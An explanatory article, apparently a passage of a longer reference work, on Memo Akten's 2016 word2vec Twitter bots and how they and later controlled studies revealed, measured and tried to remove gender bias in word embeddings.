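# Memo Akten's public demonstrations of bias in word embeddings

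## Memo Akten, word embeddings and the 2016 Google residency

In 2016 the artist Memo Akten made two Twitter bots that did arithmetic with words and posted the answers. One, @WordOfMathBias, picked random words and compared how a Google model related each of them to "man" and to "woman". The bots showed the public the output of such models in the same months that computer scientists were publishing early papers on the gender stereotypes in them.

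Akten is an artist from Istanbul who works with software. In 2016 he was also a doctoral student in machine learning at Goldsmiths, University of London. His thesis was about ways for a performer to control a neural network live, much as a pianist plays a piano. Google staff already knew his pictures. In February 2016, Tyka (2016), in *Exploring the Intersection of Art and Machine Intelligence*, a post on Google's research blog, listed Akten among the artists who had quickly taken up DeepDream, the company's 2015 technique for getting strange images out of an image-recognition network.

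The residency came from Artists and Machine Intelligence (AMI), a programme in Google's research division that began in 2016, according to Google Research. Its head, Kenric McDowell, said in Cura Magazine's *in conversation with Ben Vickers (Part 1)* that AMI gave artists funding, technical advice and contacts with engineers, philosophers and neuroscientists. McDowell conceded an "extreme power differential" between artists and a company of Google's size. The programme worked around this by finding people at Google who wanted outside criticism of their work.

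Akten's project was criticism of roughly that kind, and he noticed the irony. On the project page, memo.tv's *@WordOfMathBias* (2016), he calls himself "particularly grateful to have investigated the stereotypes and biases" in Google's word models during a Google residency, and adds a winking face. He didn't need inside access, since Google had already released its best-known word model for public download. Akten dates his essay on this part of the residency to 11 August 2016 in *Invited essays, book chapters and forewords*, a list of his writings.

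### How word2vec learns

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. Many earlier language programs gave each word an arbitrary index number, which didn't reflect that "cat" is closer in meaning to "dog" than to "parliament". Embeddings instead give similar vectors to words that people use in similar ways.

Word2vec is a method for learning such lists that Google researchers published in 2013. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues described two versions in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013). In the first, "continuous bag-of-words", the program predicts a hidden word from the average of the vectors of the words around it. In the second, "skip-gram", the program uses one word to predict its neighbours.

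Take the sentence "the queen wore her crown to parliament". A skip-gram program that reaches "queen" has to estimate how likely each word in its vocabulary is to stand nearby. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, give the basic formula:

p(neighbour | word) = exp(v′neighbour · vword) / Σ exp(v′w · vword)

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Every word has two vectors, v for its role as the given word and v′ for its role as a neighbour. The sum in the denominator runs over every word w in the vocabulary, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If "crown" appears near "queen" and the program gave this a low probability, training changes both vectors a little so that their dot product rises.

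Computing that sum for every word of a large corpus would take far too long. One of the shortcuts in the second paper, "negative sampling", compares the true neighbour with a handful of words drawn at random. Training then moves the vectors of the true pair closer together and those of the random pairs further apart. After billions of such corrections, words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors, because those vectors were trained to predict the same neighbours.

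Nobody tells the program what a word means. When the researchers plotted the vectors of countries and capital cities, they found a regular arrangement, although they had supplied no information about what a capital is. The program also learns about gender from text alone, without "male" or "female" labels. Akten told the art website Artnome in 2018 that the program starts with no information about what a verb is and ends up having learned about gender.

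### Closeness and analogies

To compare two words, researchers usually measure the angle between their vectors. The measure is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing by the lengths means that only the vectors' directions affect the result. A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. In a sample search on the release page for Google's *word2vec*, the closest words to "france" are "spain" at 0.68 and "belgium" at 0.67. A sample search for "kitten" with Akten's own software gives "puppy" at 0.78, ahead of "cat" at 0.75. Although a kitten is a young cat, "puppy" ranks higher because people write about puppies and kittens in much the same way.

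The analogy query goes one step further. It starts from a pair of words, takes the difference between them and applies that difference to a third word. The standard example is king minus man plus woman. With vectors of only two numbers the sum fits on one line. Suppose that training had produced these:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| man | (1, −1) |
| woman | (1, 1) |
| king | (4, −1) |
| queen | (4, 1) |

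Then king − man + woman = (4 − 1 + 1, −1 + 1 + 1) = (4, 1), which is the vector for queen, so the cosine is 1. King is the next closest at 0.88, followed by woman at 0.86 and man at 0.51. In this toy example, the first number seems to represent royalty and the second gender. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and a distinction such as gender is spread across many of them.

Nor does the sum land exactly on a word in a real model, and the nearest word is often one of the three that went into the query. Mikolov and colleagues therefore left the query words out of the search, a step known as input-word exclusion. The toy vectors show how much can hang on it. Many researchers first scale every vector to length 1. Do that here before adding and subtracting, and the result lies closest to "woman", at 0.996, with "queen" well behind at 0.81. Queen wins only because the rule strikes out "woman".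 (Akten advised doing the arithmetic on the unscaled vectors, and pruning the source words from the results where necessary.)

### The Google News model and Akten's smaller copy

Akten and many bias researchers used the model that made these queries popular, which Google trained on news text. Google says on the release page that the training text had about 100 billion words and that the model has 3 million entries (words and phrases), each with 300 numbers. Each additional number lets the vectors hold a finer pattern of which words occur together, according to *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026).

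In the Artnome interview, Akten spoke of a well-known model trained on "three billion words of Google News". The correct figure is roughly 100 billion, more than thirty times as many, and Akten used it himself when he released his software in 2016. The later number is probably a slip, perhaps from the model's 3 million entries, and it does not affect Akten's argument. On its release page, Google gives 3 billion words as the approximate size of two other collections, a download of Wikipedia and a set of web pages, which it suggests to people who want to train their own models.

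The size of the Google News model was a practical problem for an artist. Its 3 million entries of 300 numbers each take up 3.6 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and every query means comparing the result with each entry in turn. Many entries are odd symbols, strings of characters and variant capitalisations. During the residency, Akten wrote ofxMSAWord2Vec, a free code library that loads word embeddings into openFrameworks, a C++ toolkit popular with artists who program. With it he released a cut-down version of the "(in)famous Google News model", as it is called on memo.tv.

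Akten kept only entries on a Wiktionary list of the 100,000 most common English words. Where the model had several capitalizations of a word, such as "Paris", "PARIS" and "paris", he kept the vector of the most common form. He also removed duplicates. Many entries on the list were nonsensical and did not occur in the model. About 53,000 words remained, fewer than one in fifty of Google's entries, and the file shrank to 64 megabytes. Akten also trained a small model on about 143 million words of Wikipedia, and was surprised at how well it handled king and queen.

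Akten trimmed the Google model's vocabulary without retraining it, so the 53,000 remaining vectors kept whatever associations they had. A query on the small copy can return only fairly common English words, which makes the results more readable than those of the full model, but a word that would have come first in the full model may be missing.

### How a stereotype gets into the vectors

In news stories, "she" and "her" appear near "queen", "grandmother" and "actress". Training fits those neighbours by moving all three words in a common direction. It picks up grammar in the same way, since "quickly" and "slowly" appear in the same positions in a sentence. If reporters write "she" and "her" near "nurse" more often than near "surgeon", training also moves "nurse" further in that direction than "surgeon".

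If the toy vectors also include surgeon as (3, −1) and nurse as (3, 1), then surgeon − man + woman = (3, 1), which is "nurse". The 1 in queen's vector reflects what the word means, since a queen is by definition a woman, while the 1 in nurse's vector reflects who the nurses in the newspapers were, or how reporters wrote about them. The arithmetic treats them the same way. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found a real example in the Google News model, where the same subtraction that pairs king with queen also pairs computer programmer with homemaker.

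Why the subtraction works at all is a question that theorists have taken up again recently. One condition that earlier researchers had proposed concerns ratios. For any context word χ,

p(χ | king) / p(χ | queen) ≈ p(χ | man) / p(χ | woman)

If "beard" is a certain number of times more likely to appear near "man" than near "woman", it should be about as many times more likely to appear near "king" than near "queen". Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, built a mathematical model in which this holds exactly. Each word is a bundle of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and each attribute independently affects which other words appear nearby. These effects multiply, so they add when you take the logarithm of the co-occurrence figures. Subtracting "man" and adding "woman" therefore switches only one attribute. The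 model has no separate category for stereotypes because anything that regularly changes which words appear nearby counts as an attribute.

The position of "nurse" in a word embedding depends on how the whole range of words around it compares with the ranges around "woman" and "man", not merely on how often "nurse" appears next to either word. Bolukbasi and colleagues noted that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", because writers mention what they find unusual, yet the vector for "nurse" lies closer to the female words. Similarly, Korchinski and colleagues point out that the king and queen analogy survives even when researchers delete from the data every instance of the paired words appearing together.

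In the same month as Akten's essay, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2016) made the general argument that if a word's meaning is exactly how people use it, a machine that learns meaning from a large body of text will also absorb prejudice. The argument depends on that account of meaning. A philosopher could object that "queen" is female by definition and "nurse" is not, however newspapers use the words. The objection is fair for English, but word2vec has no access to definitions and learns only from usage.

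Two years later, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) published direct evidence that the association comes from the text, in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*. In embeddings trained on twenty years of New York Times articles, they measured how much closer science words lay to male terms, and arts words to female terms, with 0 meaning no difference. They estimated how much each article contributed to the gap, removed the 10,000 that contributed most, less than 1% of the corpus, and trained word2vec again. The measure fell from 1.35 to 0.11, while the model solved ordinary analogies about as well as before. In their tests with GloVe, a related method, removing articles at random had almost no effect.

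The size of the drop calls for some caution because the measure depends heavily on a few rare words. "Astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest in their groups, and a small number of articles can shift their vectors a long way. The articles were mostly unremarkable, such as profiles and obituaries of male scientists or a list of an academy of sciences' new members, nearly all of them men. An editor searching the archive for sexist sentences would have kept most of them. Some of the most influential articles used synonyms and none of the test's own science or arts words.

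## What the two Twitter bots did and what they showed

Akten's more general bot, @WordOfMath, picked a few random words, randomly added and subtracted their vectors, and tweeted the words closest to the result. Akten describes this as a "random, unconditional search" of the model (*@WordOfMath*, memo.tv, 2016). The tweets came without comment, so readers had to work out whether an answer meant anything or whether they were supplying the meaning themselves.

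Some of the sums read like jokes. "Twitter" plus "bot" gives "memes", "human" minus "god" gives "animal", and "beard" minus "justified" minus "space" plus "doctrine" gives "theology" and "preacher". The most disturbing is "sex" minus "love", which gives "intercourse", "prostitution", "masturbation" and "rape". "Love" minus "sex" gives "adore".

All four answers in that pair may lie close to "sex" even before "love" is subtracted, because newspapers print "sex" near words for sexual acts and sexual crimes. The pair may therefore not show what remains of sex without love. To find out what subtracting "love" contributed, a reader would need the list of words closest to "sex" alone, which Akten didn't publish. Two other results suggest that the subtraction sometimes has very little effect. In the notes that accompany his code, Akten lists "animal" as the answer to both "human" minus "god" and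 "human" minus "love".

Akten is open about having chosen the examples, which he calls "highly curated" on the project page. In the code notes, he says he picked interesting results from the top five. The examples therefore can't show how often the bot produced something striking. The two lists also differ on "science" plus "god", which gives "animal" on the project page but "mankind" and "metaphysics" in the notes. "Animal" is also the answer to "human" minus "god" two lines above on the page, so this may be a copying slip. If so, it's instructive, because "animal" seems about as meaningful there as "metaphysics".

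### How the bias bot worked

@WordOfMathBias gave its readers something to compare. Akten writes that research on the stereotypes in word models inspired it. The bot took one random word and ran two queries on it. With "organization", one of the examples on the project page, the steps were these:

1. The bot paired "organization" with "man" and looked for the counterpart for "woman". It found "advocacy", "group", "association" and "charities".
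2. It swapped the roles, pairing "organization" with "woman" and looking for the counterpart for "man". It found "group", "team", "association" and "club".

The page doesn't print the formula. However, the output has the form of an analogy query, and Akten's code notes use king − man + woman as their example of one. The bot therefore most likely calculated

organization − man + woman

for the first list and

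organization − woman + man

for the second.

The results for "king" support this. *Word2Vec*, a journal column by Church (2016), lists the ten words closest to king − man + woman in the Google News model. The bot's answers are "queen", "monarch", "princess" and "sultan", which are numbers 1, 2, 3 and 9 on that list, in the same order. This is good evidence for the formula, but it doesn't explain why the bot left out numbers 4 to 8. Two of them are the phrases "crown prince" and "queen consort", which Akten's trimmed copy of the model probably lacks. The other three are "prince", "kings" and "queens".

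The bot may have skipped any word that contains, or is contained in, the query word or an earlier answer. That rule would remove all three words, because "kings" contains "king", "queens" contains "queen", and "princess" contains "prince". It would also explain why "car" isn't among the answers for "cars". Akten mentions no such rule, so this is a guess. Whatever the reason, the bot's four answers for "king" were not the four closest words.

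Neither bot still posts. All that survives is the code notes and the two project pages, which point to the old Twitter accounts. No separate threads by Akten on the subject have turned up.

### The ten pairs of lists

The bias bot's page on memo.tv has a table of ten random words with four answers in each direction. The table sorts the answers by whether they appear in both lists or only one.

| Random word | In both lists | Only for "woman" | Only for "man" |
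|---|---|---|---|
| king | monarch, sultan | queen, princess | prince, ruler |
| requested | asked, ordered | consented, demanded | instructed, agreed |
| likes | loves, prefers | adores, enjoys | relishes, knows |
| characters | protagonist | heroines, actresses, actors | villains, monsters, comic |
| cars | vehicles, automobiles, trucks | sedan | vans |
| chewed | chewing, gnawed, swallowed | eaten | gobbled |
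| organization | group, association | advocacy, charities | team, club |
| social | cultural | gender, mothers, welfare | sociological, youth, intellectual |
| eyelids | lips, eyelashes | vagina, cheeks | nostrils, forehead |
| pail | jug, jar | tub, tray | bucket, colander |

Some of these pairs look like stereotypes. Organizations for "woman" are charities and advocacy groups, while for "man" they are teams and clubs. "Social" leads to "mothers" and "welfare" in one direction and to "intellectual" in the other. "Characters" gives heroines and actresses for "woman", and villains and monsters for "man".

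The results for "requested" are harder to interpret. A man who instructs and a woman who consents fit an old stereotype, but the same two lists also include a woman who demanded and a man who agreed. By quoting only one of these pairs, someone could present the results as either a neat example of bias or a neat counterexample.

Then there are the dull ones. For "cars", three of the four answers are the same in both directions, and the remaining difference is between a sedan and vans. "Chewed" is much the same. "Pail" gives kitchen and household containers either way, and the colander is on the man's side. Across the ten words, 20 of the 40 answers in the "woman" lists also appear in the matching "man" lists. (Akten gives no such figure; the count is this reference's own.)

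The other 20 are not all evidence of bias either. "Queen", "princess", "heroines", "actresses", "mothers" and "vagina" are female by definition or anatomy, so a model that connects them with "woman" has learned what the words mean. Among the words on the male side, only "prince" is male in this way. For the male version of "characters", the bot returned villains and monsters, who can be of either sex. A likely reason for the imbalance is that English writers often specify when a person is female but not when a person is male, though ten words are far too few to establish that.

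### Why the bot never answered with the same word

If a model treated men and women exactly alike, the obvious counterpart of "cars" would be "cars". But the bot did not return the random word it was given in any of the twenty lists, which fits the advice in Akten's code notes to remove the query words. Excluding these words can change what an analogy seems to prove.

A small example shows how. Suppose that man is (5, −0.2), woman is (5, 0.2), doctor is (4, −0.1) and nurse is (4, 1). Then

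doctor − man + woman = (4, −0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2) = (4, 0.3)

The cosine between this result and "doctor" is 0.995, compared with 0.986 for "nurse". ("Woman" scores 0.999, because with only two numbers all these vectors point in nearly the same direction, but it is also a query word.) The result is closer to "doctor" because the step from "man" to "woman" raises the second number by only 0.4, while "nurse" is 1.1 above "doctor". Excluding the query words leaves only "nurse", which becomes the answer. A reader who sees "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" cannot tell that "doctor" was closer to the result.

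Real models behave like this nearly all the time. Two months before Akten's essay, Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran a standard set of analogy questions without the exclusion. The closest word was the query's starting word (the equivalent of "doctor" here) in 93% of cases and the added word (the equivalent of "woman") in another 5%.

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, applied the point to the best-known examples of gender bias. They changed the usual programs so that these could return the query words, and ran the examples again on the Google News model:

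| Query | Query words barred | Query words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to … | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to … | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to … | homemaker | computer programmer |

Nissim and colleagues argue that it is unfair to blame the model for not answering "doctor" when the program could not return that word. Excluding the query words makes sense in ordinary tests, where the right answer is always a fourth word. When they lifted the exclusion in those tests, average accuracy with the standard formula fell from 0.71 to 0.21. The exclusion causes trouble only when the unbiased answer would be one of the query words. In a footnote, they credit an essay from the AMI residency, evidently Akten's, for noticing earlier that the results change when the program may return the query words.

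In the 2019 preprint of the same article, Nissim and colleagues make a second objection, that the arithmetic doesn't separate who does a job from whom the job is for. Several of the top answers for "woman" and "doctor", among them "obstetrician" and "midwife", are professions whose patients are women. If you replace "woman" with "dog", the answer is "veterinarian", where dogs are clearly the patients. The same doubt applies to the bot's "charities" and "advocacy", which could be organizations that women run or organizations that help women.

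Computer scientists working on bias knew about the exclusion from the start. In an appendix to their 2016 paper, Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that excluding the starting word tends to make the program return a near-synonym, so the same two words often form an analogy in both directions. When they used the simple formula to generate pairs for "she" and "he", they got "seventh" and "sixth", "thousands" and "tens", and "unemployment rate" and "jobless rate". The bot's "cars" and "vehicles" is another such pair.

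Bolukbasi and colleagues used a different formula for their main experiment. It finds pairs of words that are not too far apart and whose difference points in nearly the same direction as the difference between "she" and "he". Kai-Wei Chang, who co-wrote the paper, made this defence on Twitter in May 2019, when other researchers raised the problem. It is a good defence of the experiment but not of the paper's title, because the "homemaker" analogy came from the simple formula, as Nissim and colleagues note.

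Critiques of word analogies now routinely list input-word exclusion as a problem. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) includes it in its survey and describes a similar shortcut in later language models, which may solve some analogies by choosing a word that goes with the third term and ignoring the first two.

### What the reversal controls for

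The criticism does most damage to a single analogy quoted on its own. Akten's bot always printed two lists, and the second works as a partial control for the first. Write x for the random word, y for a possible answer scaled to length 1, and g for woman − man. The program then ranks the possible answers by these scores:

"woman" list: y · x + y · g

"man" list: y · x − y · g

The full cosine also divides by the length of the query vector, but this is the same for every answer in a list, so it doesn't affect the order. The term y · x, which measures the answer's closeness to the random word, is the same in both lists, while y · g, which measures how far the answer leans towards "woman" rather than "man", changes sign. "Vehicles" is so close to "cars" that the gender term doesn't remove it from either list.

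If both lists are the top answers from the same pool of words, then every word that appears only in the "woman" list leans at least as far towards "woman" as every word that appears only in the "man" list. This is because each word scored at least as high as the other in its own list, and adding those two inequalities cancels the closeness terms. Excluding the input words can't produce such a difference, because it removes the same three words in both directions. So in Akten's model "charities" leans further towards "woman" than "team" does, and "welfare" further than "intellectual". The filtering in the "king" lists could cause occasional exceptions.

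With the toy vectors, the control is the reversed query, doctor − woman + man, which gives (4, −0.5). When the query words are excluded, the answer is again "nurse", so the bot would have printed "nurse" for both men and women, and the stereotype would not have been visible in the tweet. It would still have been visible in the scores, since the cosine for "nurse" is 0.986 for the original query and only 0.933 for the reversed one, but the bot's page gives no scores.

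Linzen proposed the same calculation as a check on analogy tests. If a program finds the expected word even when it moves in the opposite direction, it must be finding the word mostly because the word is close to the starting point. For plurals ("banana" to "bananas"), going the wrong way still produced the right answer 45% of the time. Seeing both directions side by side can also make a reader harder to mislead. Nissim and colleagues describe how Manzini and colleagues, in a 2019 paper on racial bias, accidentally ran a query the wrong way round and still found an answer, further down the list, that seemed to confirm the bias they expected.

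The reversal shows only which of two words leans further towards "woman", not by how much, and the same reasoning applies to "sedan" and "vans" as to "charities" and "team". If Akten had replaced "man" and "woman" with any other pair, such as "Tuesday" and "Thursday", the two lists would probably also have differed in places. Without a baseline of that kind, nobody can say whether 20 shared answers out of 40 is many or few. Linzen's simplest baseline, printing the words closest to "organization" without any arithmetic, would also have helped by showing which of them the gender step removes.

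Some evidence suggests that a gender signal would survive such a comparison. *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) splits the analogy score into similar parts for forty kinds of word pair in the Google News model. The closeness of the two words in a pair was the largest part. The part from a shared direction was usually much smaller, but it was positive for all forty kinds. The paper also compares true pairs, such as France and Paris, with shuffled ones, such as France and Beijing, and finds that the true pairs had a more regular direction. It concludes that the standard test is bad, although several popular embeddings do contain the regularities the test was meant to detect.

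The bot might have tweeted rather different lists if it had defined the gender direction with "he" and "she" instead of "man" and "woman". Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, scored 320 professions in the Google News model with ten word pairs, including these two and "mother" and "father". On two of the three scores they compared, only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way for every pair, and on the third fewer than 15% did. On one measure, "surgeon" scores as male with "she" and "he" but female with "woman" and "man". On another, "surgeon" scores as male and "surgeons" as female. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the "homemaker" analogy to word similarity and not to social bias, but say they don't think embeddings are free of bias.

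The bot compared one word at a time, and Akten published no significance test to show whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. Such tests usually compare whole sets of words, as the WEAT does, so that the quirks of any one word matter less.

Akten also didn't explain how he chose the ten examples. He calls the selection "highly curated" only on the page for @WordOfMath. The dull pairs, such as the one with the pail, suggest that he didn't choose the examples only to shock readers. But he almost certainly picked "king" by hand, perhaps to show readers a familiar case first, since it is the textbook example of word arithmetic. If the bot drew evenly from the 53,000 words of the trimmed model, the chance of finding "king" among ten draws would be about 1 in 5,300. He doesn't say whether he also picked "organization" or "social" by hand.

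## What controlled studies of word embeddings found

Computer scientists had found gender stereotypes in word embeddings before Akten made the bias bot. On memo.tv, he cites two works as its inspiration, but only by number. They are probably the July 2016 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues and *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, which covers a wider range of prejudices.

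This pairing is an inference, and the dates fit Bolukbasi's paper better. In July, Bryson (2016) wrote on her blog that another team had "somewhat scooped" hers, which had many results but no public draft. Her team released a draft on 24 August, thirteen days after the date of Akten's essay, and *Science* published the final version in April 2017. Akten could have cited the work only if he wrote or updated the bot's page after the draft appeared. That is quite possible, since the page gives no date beyond 2016, and his code notes mention @WordOfMath but not the bias bot, which suggests that the bias bot came later.

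Neither team was the first to find this bias. About nine months before Bolukbasi's paper, the historian Ben Schmidt's *Rejecting the gender binary* (2015) explored gendered language in a word2vec model he had trained on some 14 million student reviews from RateMyProfessors. Bolukbasi and colleagues credit him with finding the bias independently and proposing a simpler way to remove it. Akten was also experimenting with word arithmetic before their paper appeared, and by 5 July a GitHub user, moonmilk, was trying out his code in *messing around with ofxMSAWord2Vec*. But the bias bot publicized a finding that researchers had already made.

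### Ten word pairs and 150 analogies

Bolukbasi and colleagues used the Google News model, cut down to 26,377 lower-case words and phrases, about half as many entries as in Akten's copy. Akten's bot represented gender with a single pair of words, "man" and "woman", but the researchers used ten pairs, partly because "man" can also mean people in general and can be a verb or an exclamation.

The researchers checked each pair of gendered words against human opinion. Crowd workers suggested words that are male or female by definition, such as "waitress", and words that are so only by stereotype, such as "sewing". The researchers then counted how often a word lay closer to the expected half of the pair. For "woman" and "man", the pair Akten's bot used, this was true of 90% of the definitional words and 83% of the stereotyped ones. For "she" and "he", the figures were 92% and 89%. Only "female"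 and "male" had a lower score on stereotypes than the bot's pair, at 75%, so Akten's choice was usable but not the best available.

The researchers subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each of the ten pairs and found the single direction that best accounted for the differences, which they call the gender direction, g. If every vector has length 1, the dot product w · g measures how far a word w leans towards one gender. Using "she" and "he" alone, they found "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" at the female end of a list of occupations, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the male end. Crowd workers who had no part in building the model rated how stereotyped each occupation is, and their ratings agreed moderately with these positions, with a rank correlation of 0.51.

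For the analogies, a program scored pairs of words (x, y) with this formula:

score(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if ‖x − y‖ ≤ 1, otherwise 0

The cutoff keeps only words that are fairly close in meaning. Ten workers in the United States then judged each of the 150 best pairs, answering whether it made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. They judged 72 pairs appropriate, such as queen and king, and 29 stereotyped, or 19%. All ten saw a stereotype in "midwife" and "doctor", and nine in "sewing" and "carpentry". (The paper counts five votes out of ten as a majority, but its printed ratings give 29 stereotyped pairs only if ties don't count. With ties there are 38, or 25%.)

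Unlike Akten's ten examples, these 150 pairs came from a fixed rule, and people who hadn't built the model judged them. The 19% applies only to the highest-scoring pairs out of roughly 350 million possible ones, so it doesn't measure how much of the model's vocabulary is biased.

### Testing whole sets of words

Caliskan and colleagues based their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people sort words as fast as they can by pressing keys. People usually sort faster when the words that share a key seem to belong together. Someone who is quicker when female names share a key with family words than with career words has, on this measure, an association between women and family. WEAT replaces reaction time with cosine similarity.

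The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as male and female names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as career and family words. For each target word w, it calculates

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

A positive number means that w lies closer to the career words. If A contained only "woman" and B only "man", s would be the lean towards "woman" that separates the bias bot's two lists. WEAT thus measures much the same thing as the bot, but averages it over many words. The effect size is

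d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all target words

With sets of equal size, d cannot exceed 2, because any gap between the two averages also increases the standard deviation.

The significance test repeatedly shuffles the target words into two new sets of the same size and counts how often the shuffled sets differ more than the real ones. Eight names on each side can be divided in 12,870 ways, so a difference larger than nearly all the others is unlikely to be due to chance. With one word on each side, such as the bot's "charities" and "team", there are only two possible divisions. The real one would show the larger difference half the time by chance, so no single pair of words could produce a significant result. Caliskan and colleagues say that comparisons of two words are "noisy" because most words have several meanings, which is why they use "small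 baskets of terms".

The main tests used embeddings that the makers of GloVe, a method related to word2vec, had trained on 840 billion words of web text. The supplement reports the same tests on the full Google News model.

| Target words | Attribute words | d, GloVe | d, Google News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Male names, female names | Career, family | 1.81 | 1.89 |
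| Mathematics, arts | Male terms, female terms | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science, arts | Male terms, female terms | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| European-American names, African-American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Young people's names, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.21 | −0.08 |

The comparison of flowers and insects is a check on the test itself. Nearly everyone finds flowers more pleasant than insects, so a working test should detect this. The result for names, careers and families is close to the maximum in both models. The result for mathematics and arts is weaker, with p-values of 0.018 and 0.027.

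The Google News model showed no significant bias toward young people's names (p = 0.57), and its racial result was less than half as strong as GloVe's. Caliskan and colleagues attribute the noisier results to the smaller news corpus, in which many of the names are rare. They also warn against comparing d with the effect sizes of human tests, because the subjects in a WEAT are words and nobody knows whose attitudes a crawl of the web represents.

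In a second analysis, Caliskan and colleagues compared the gender lean of 50 job words in GloVe with the percentage of US workers in each job who were women in 2015, and found a correlation of 0.90. They had to simplify some job titles ("chemical engineer" became "engineer") and drop others, but that alone seems unlikely to explain so close a match. The lean of the job words in GloVe also correlated at 0.88 with their lean in the Google News model. The bot's readers had no such outside figures to check its answers against.

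Chaloner and Maldonado (2019), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings across Domains*, ran five WEAT gender tests on several models. The Google News model showed significant bias in all five, including tests of intelligence against appearance (d = 0.98) and strength against weakness (d = 0.89). A model trained on 400 million tweets showed it only in the test of career against family. A model trained on medical papers with a narrow context window showed it in none, and its mathematics words were more closely associated with female terms than its arts words were (d = −1.40). Because WEAT did not find bias in every model, the result for the news model is more convincing. Akten's page doesn't compare the Google model with his Wikipedia one.

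### Removing the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias, in two steps. The first, "neutralize", deletes the gender component of every word that isn't gendered by definition and scales the result back to length 1:

new w = (w − (w · g)g) / ‖w − (w · g)g‖

To decide which words to leave alone, they picked 218 gendered words such as "actress" using dictionary definitions, and a classifier extended the list to 6,449 of the model's 3 million entries. The second step, "equalize", makes the words in pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" identical except for gender and places them at equal distances on either side of neutral, so that "babysit" ends up equally close to both. This can also remove useful distinctions, because English speakers can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" one.

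After these two steps, workers judged 6% of the top 150 analogies stereotyped, down from 19%. With ties included, the figure fell from 25% to 9%. The ratings were not always reliable. Seven of the ten workers saw a gender stereotype in a pair that put "colts" with "she" and "mares" with "he". For "he is to doctor as she is to", the program now gave "physician" instead of "nurse". That is about as neutral as an answer can be, since the program excludes input words and so could not answer "doctor". On a standard set of analogy questions, the model scored 57.0, the same as before.

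The bias bot would have detected no bias in the debiased model. After equalizing, the difference between "woman" and "man" lies entirely along the gender direction, where every neutralized word has a value of zero. The gender term in the bot's arithmetic would therefore be zero for all neutralized words, and they would appear in the same order in both lists. The lists could differ only in where they placed words such as "queen" or "actresses", which are not neutralized.

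Yet much of the bias would still be there, as Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed. A toy example with three numbers per word makes the problem visible. The second number is gender, and the third stands for everything else that texts about mostly female jobs have in common:

| Word | Before | After neutralizing (unscaled) |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (3, 1, 2) | (3, 0, 2) |
| receptionist | (2, 1, 2) | (2, 0, 2) |
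| surgeon | (3, −1, −2) | (3, 0, −2) |

After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to "woman" than to "man", but it is still grouped with jobs associated with women. Its cosine similarity to "receptionist" is 0.98 both before and after debiasing, while its similarity to "surgeon" rises only from 0.29 to 0.38.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in the original Google News model, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. They then used a program to sort the debiased vectors into two groups without giving it any gender information. The groups matched the words' original gender lean 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing and about 50% by chance. In another experiment, they trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words, and it predicted the original lean of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy. They also repeated three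 of Caliskan's tests with male and female names. All three results were still significant, though the science and arts result was only just so (p = 0.0467).

Some of this is arguably topic rather than prejudice. The most male words include "rookie" and "training camp", the most female ones include "bra" and "breastfeeding", and any decent embedding should separate sport from clothing and childcare. Bolukbasi and colleagues had made a similar point about "mathematician" and "geometry", which both lean male but are close for good reason. Gonen and Goldberg are more worried about what a program can do with the groups. Whatever the reason the words cluster, software that screens job applications could learn from past hiring to prefer words from the male group without ever using "he" or "she". Gonen and Goldberg dismiss stereotyped analogies as "party tricks", a description that would cover both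 the bot's lists and the "homemaker" example.

The two 2016 teams disagreed about whether to debias embeddings. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended using debiased embeddings in most cases. Caliskan's team argued in their draft that bias and meaning are the same thing, so removing one harms the other. In *Language is biased. What should engineers do?*, written that August, Schmidt (2016) compared the two papers and objected that telling engineers to consult ethicists first would in practice mean telling them to do nothing. He thought it obvious that a job-recommendation program should be debiased, though perhaps only at the point of use.

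Gonen and Goldberg's results suggest that the analogy score stayed the same because the debiasing method changed little besides the gender direction. The unchanged score therefore doesn't rule out that debiasing harms meaning, since a deeper correction might do more damage.

### What a random search can find that a fixed list can't

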